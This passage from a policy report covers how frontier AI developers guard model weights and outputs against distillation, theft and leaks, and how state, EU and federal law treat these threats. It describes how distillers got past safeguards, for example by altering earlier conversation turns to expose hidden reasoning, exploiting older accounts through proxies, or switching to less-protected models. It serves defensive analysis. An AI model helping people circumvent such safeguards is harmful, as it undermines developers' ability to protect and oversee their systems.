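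Other defences make the answers less useful for training. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and this reasoning is valuable to a copier because it shows how to reach the answer. Claude gives users a summary of it instead. A smaller model also shortened and paraphrased the notes that Fable 5 writes between steps of a long task. Base models that Anthropic trained on the protected transcripts gained clearly less in programming and hacking than those trained on unprotected ones, but the results for biology were mixed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

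Distillers had already found ways to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, often by altering earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic responded with a restriction called preserved thinking, which blocks such changes. According to Anthropic's help pages, it covers all accounts that reach Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 through software, but only accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A proxy service with older accounts can still avoid it on those two models.

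In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that the company's new methods together cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That is a large improvement if it lasts, but it measures how much reasoning distillers obtain, not how much their models learn. The figures may also omit distillers who escape detection.

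Even a 99 per cent cut could leave a large campaign with plenty of data. Reducing Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to 1.5 million usable ones would still leave it with 150 times the 10,000 transcripts in Anthropic's definition of a successful attack. The drop also came soon after the agencies' advisory, which *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September. Some distillers may have cut back for fear of sanctions, though the new technical defences are the more direct explanation.

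The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. This could waste a distiller's money, but a legitimate customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies warn that the Chinese companies check answers for signs of such countermeasures.

Lawfare expects government efforts against the proxy services to have limited effect because the trade is sophisticated and profitable. Proxies collect free sign-up credits in bulk, split one subscription among several users and sell records of their customers' conversations. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has distilled an American model, others can distil that company's model without dealing with an American developer.

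### Why better defences could encourage theft

Anthropic expects its defences against distillation to make its weights a more attractive target for theft. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that identity checks, stored requests and distillation defences all make it harder to use a model without safeguards, so stealing the weights becomes comparatively more worthwhile.

The earlier formula for the attacker's calculation compared theft with doing nothing. An attacker who could distil the model instead will prefer theft only if

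p·V − c − a·S > D

where D is the expected profit from distillation. Suppose a company expects theft to bring in $100 million after all costs and risks, and distillation $300 million. It will choose distillation. If new defences cut the profit from distillation to $30 million, theft becomes the better choice, although stealing the weights is no easier than before.

The argument applies only to attackers who can both distil a model and steal its weights. A company that can rent fake accounts from a proxy service may have no one who can break into a guarded data centre, though a state with that ability might help it. Distillers also have an easier alternative to theft as long as some good models are less protected than others. According to Anthropic, when Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu's staff, they turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, expressly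 because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Distillers should therefore have the most reason to steal weights if all the leading developers block distillation. There appears to be no public evidence so far that they have turned to theft.

Distillation also cannot replace the theft of an unreleased model, because outsiders cannot send it requests. A state that wants such a model has reason to steal the weights, however good the defences against distillation are.

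### Leaks of research insights

A competitor can also copy the methods that produced the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance. At that rate, someone who obtained two years' worth of unpublished improvements could train an equally good model with roughly an eighth of the computing power.

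The RAND team drew on a workshop with 20 experts and identified 44 ways for insights to leak. Many involve no hacking. An employee may give something away at a conference or a party, or a stranger may overhear a phone call. The experts rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest. Some of the most valuable insights are the easiest to pass on. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, relies on an attention mechanism that can be explained in conversation, so limiting outgoing data would not stop an idea like that from leaking.

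The main defence is compartmentalisation, or telling each employee only what their work requires. This conflicts with how researchers collaborate, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest levels to disrupt daily work more than the equivalent protection for weights would. A developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communications, and might need the government's help to vet them.

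A stolen insight is less useful at first than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to build a model with it. But a company that has those can use the insight in every model it trains afterwards, whereas a stolen model gradually becomes obsolete.

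## How can locks and tracing be combined, and what does the law require?

A developer can use locks to keep most thieves out and tracing to identify those who get through. The combination works well against insiders and customers, whom the developer knows by name, but poorly against a state that keeps a stolen model to itself. Three American states require developers to describe how they guard their weights, but none sets a minimum standard. The European Union's code of practice goes further, but signing it is voluntary.

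### Five kinds of attacker

| Attacker | What locks contribute | What tracing contributes | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic criminal | Software updates, security keys and encrypted storage stop most attempts | Payment records can lead police to someone who sells a copy | A forgotten copy on a weak server; criminals whose governments will not arrest them |
| Insider | Two-person approval and a cap on outgoing data make it hard to act alone | Logs connect each use of the weights to a person with a career to lose | Two insiders working together; someone who has already left the country |
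| Customer hosting a copy | Encrypted weights and sealed chips hinder copying | A mark shows whose copy leaked, and a contract can attach a penalty | Misuse that stays private; a customer that was itself robbed |
| Rival company | Locks protect the weights but not the model's answers | Account records can expose distillation, and sanctions hurt a company that needs foreign investors | Distillation through resellers; companies with no business abroad |
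| State | Strong locks delay the theft and make it expensive | Forensic evidence and spies may support sanctions | A theft nobody notices, or one worth more to the state than any likely penalty |

An attacker can fit two of these descriptions. For example, an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service has an insider's access and a state's protection, and may leave the country before anyone reads the logs.

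### Why access logs do both jobs

Suppose an engineer normally reads two gigabytes of a model's weights a day and one night reads 300. A program that checks the access log as it is written can cut the connection before the copy is complete, which makes the log part of the access control. The next morning, investigators can use the same log entry to find out whose account it was and who approved the request.

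Logs also combine with locks better than marks do. Imagine that a buyer offers an employee $5 million for the weights. The attempt would cost the employee $100,000, and punishment would cost the equivalent of $10 million. The attacker's calculation then gives the risk of punishment needed to deter the theft:

| Chance that the theft succeeds | Share of all attempts the developer must punish | Share of successful thefts it must punish if a mark is the only clue |
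|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 48% |
| 20% | 9% | 45% |

Better locks reduce a thief's expected gain, so a smaller risk of punishment is enough to deter theft. A developer that keeps logs gets the full benefit of that reduction, because logs also expose failed attempts. If the developer relies on a mark alone, better locks reduce the thief's risk of being traced almost as much as they reduce the expected gain.

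A log identifies a person only if every employee has a separate account, and it should be stored where the people it covers cannot edit it. It also has to keep entries long enough to cover a late discovery. Google learned about Linwei Ding's conference appearance 19 months after his first upload, so a log that kept entries for one year would have lost those from the first seven months.

### Copies outside the developer's control

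A developer can usually start an investigation in its own data centre with the logs and use marks as a backup. Once a copy is on a customer's machines, the customer keeps the logs and can lose, alter or withhold them, so the developer may have to rely on the mark, the only evidence that is copied along with the file.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues consider proof of ownership insufficient when many customers hold the same model.

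### A model on a ministry's own machines

Suppose a defence ministry wants to use a frontier model on secret documents that it cannot send to the developer's servers. The developer agrees to install a copy in the ministry's data centre.

The developer delivers encrypted weights on servers that decrypt them only inside genuine chips running approved software, and a hardware cap limits outgoing data. Because the ministry's secret network has no outside connection, the developer can't release the key over the internet each time the servers start, as it normally could. It could instead issue keys that expire after 90 days and send an engineer with each new one. The clock has to be inside the sealed hardware, or the ministry could set it back. If the ministry breaks the agreement, the developer withholds the next key.

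This arrangement resembles DRM, because the customer has the machine, the key and plenty of time. A ministry that can call on an intelligence service may well be able to open the chips. The locks are more likely to stop a dishonest administrator or an outside hacker than the ministry.

The developer therefore marks the copy, using a different code for each site if the ministry has a backup data centre. In a dispute, the ministry could say that the developer made the leaked copy itself, since the developer owns every part of the mark. An outside auditor could prevent this by choosing the code at random, making the copy and keeping the code secret unless a leak occurs. The developer's staff would be very unlikely to guess the code, since Liu and colleagues' scheme has 4.3 billion of them.

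A mark does not show whether the ministry leaked the model or was robbed, but a contract can make the distinction less important. It could require the ministry to pay a fixed sum whenever its copy appears elsewhere, regardless of fault. If the sum is $50 million and the yearly risk of a leak is 2 per cent, the ministry's expected cost is $1 million a year. A security measure that halves the risk saves it an expected $500,000 a year, so it has reason to buy one that costs $300,000.

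Suing a government is difficult, especially over a secret system. Withholding updates and future models is a more realistic penalty, but it has little effect if a competitor offers something as good. It is easier to make a private company pay than a government.

The contract also has to specify who secures what. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), NIST's draft on AI data centres treats security as a responsibility shared by the operator, the users and the model's owner, but its measures apply mainly to the operator. In this case, the ministry is both operator and user. Wiley expects contracts to incorporate the finished guidance, as they have earlier NIST publications. The draft doesn't cover buildings or staff, so the developer and the ministry would have to agree on those themselves.

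Auditors with security clearance would inspect the site before delivery and without notice afterwards. They would check the seals, compare the list of people with access against the logs, and try to get data past the cap. An inspection can reveal a broken lock or a gap in the logs, but not a copy that someone made between visits and hid well.

If a suspicious model appears online, the developer could proceed as follows:

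1. Preserve its own records and ask a small group at the ministry to preserve theirs, before a guilty employee has time to delete anything.
2. Test the suspect service with a few of the secret phrases. Each phrase gives the operator a chance to notice and block it, so the developer should keep some in reserve.
3. Obtain the weights if possible, since the mark is easier to read from them. Liu and colleagues suggest a court order or a purchase on the grey market.
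4. Have the auditor compare the mark with the sealed code.
5. If they match, withhold the next key, look for signs of a break-in and warn the authorities about what the model can do.

### What American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These duties don't apply to a developer that builds an equally dangerous model with less computing. California must review its definitions every year from 2027.

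| Law | Takes effect | What it mainly demands | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Disclosure | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Disclosure | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Disclosure, checked by an auditor | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

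SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words. None of the three laws requires encryption, a cap on outgoing data or any particular security level.

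The laws have some preventive effect because developers must also follow their own frameworks. For example, a company can be fined if it promises two-person approval and then drops it. The effect is limited because a company can promise very little and the fines are small. A fine of one million dollars is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Such an audit might catch a safeguard that has been off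 for months, as Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were. But the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether a foreign intelligence service could get in.

All three states require developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must also report catastrophic harm, such as an attack by the model that causes more than $1 billion in damage. But a spy agency that secretly copies a model may hurt nobody for months, and during that time the developer may not have to report the theft to any of the states.

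An earlier version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, counted theft or accidental release of weights as an incident if it clearly increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody was hurt. The amended law dropped that wording. It also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the state's new AI office can add reporting requirements, so it may be able to cover some of the incidents the amended law leaves out.

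### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires adequate security for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or by using another method (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

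The code requires prevention as well as disclosure, but it does not specify a RAND security level. Each developer sets its own "Security Goal", stating which attackers it intends to withstand. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The code cites RAND's study only as an example of guidance that developers can compare their measures with. An example framework from the evaluation group METR, by contrast, sets SL3 as a minimum.

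The measures themselves are more specific than anything in the state laws:

- a register of every device and place where the weights are stored;
- encryption in storage and in transit, and confidential computing "as appropriate";
- a review at least every six months of who and what may access the weights;
- background checks on people who could read or change them;
- limits on how fast data can leave.

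A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The register helps with both locks and tracing, because the developer can use it to find forgotten copies before a theft and to narrow the search after one. In the ministry example, the register would have to include the ministry's servers.

The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This matches the argument that guarding a model does little for safety once more capable open models exist.

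Developers that follow the code have to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody has been hurt. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that someone has copied its weights. Its first report to the EU's AI Office is due by 6 March, but it may not have to report to any of the three states. If it learns on 1 June that the theft has led to a death, it has until 4 June to report to New York and Illinois and until 16 June to report to California.

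These deadlines all start when the developer finds out. A company with poor monitoring can miss a theft for a year without reporting late.

### Export controls and bills in Congress

Export controls restrict who a model's owner may give it to. They prevent some otherwise lawful transfers and punish owners who ignore them, but they do not physically protect the weights from a thief.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, the first American rule to control exports of model weights. It generally required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

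The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 applied to only two models but went further by covering even foreigners inside the United States, according to Khawam. Sending a disk of weights to another country is plainly an export, but answering a foreigner's question on an American server is less obviously one. If the ministry in the example were foreign, a similar order could stop the developer from delivering the weights or a new key.

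Congress had passed none of the three main bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of models and let the government block dangerous ones, so they aim mainly at prevention. They differ in what else they would require:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to meet.
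- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Approval before release does little for a model that someone steals during development. Evaluators inside the company might notice weak security earlier.

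### Who should pay for the harm a stolen model does?

The state laws fine developers for poor disclosure or broken promises, and the money does not go to people harmed by a stolen model. New York and Illinois also bar private lawsuits under their laws. A victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, and New York's act leaves the developer free to argue that someone else, such as the thief, is responsible.

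The argument for making developers liable is that they choose how much to spend on security while others bear most of the risk. In the earlier example, a security upgrade was worth $10 million to the developer and $110 million to society. If the developer had to compensate everyone harmed, it would pay up to $110 million for the upgrade.

Opponents of liability reply that a company robbed by a foreign intelligence service is a victim. No developer can reliably keep out the most capable states, so liability would punish some companies that had taken every reasonable precaution. It might not improve their security either. If an upgrade cost $5 billion and was expected to prevent less than that in damages, the developer would do better to skip it and pay any damages. Liability could also make tracing harder, because a company that may owe billions has a reason not to look closely for a theft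 or report one.

But the people a stolen model harms are victims too, and they had no say in how the developer guarded it. Making developers liable only for carelessness answers most of the objection. A developer would pay if it had left out standard protections or concealed the theft, but not if a state had defeated strong protections. Developers would then have an incentive to blame a state for every theft, so the court would need good logs and forensic evidence to decide whether the developer should pay.

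Courts would also need an agreed definition of standard protection. Work on one has begun. The programme of a July 2026 workshop at NIST (2026) listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 Task Force's requirements. Until a definition is widely accepted, each side in a lawsuit could find experts to support its view of what the developer should have done, since RAND's own experts disagreed about several of the strictest measures.
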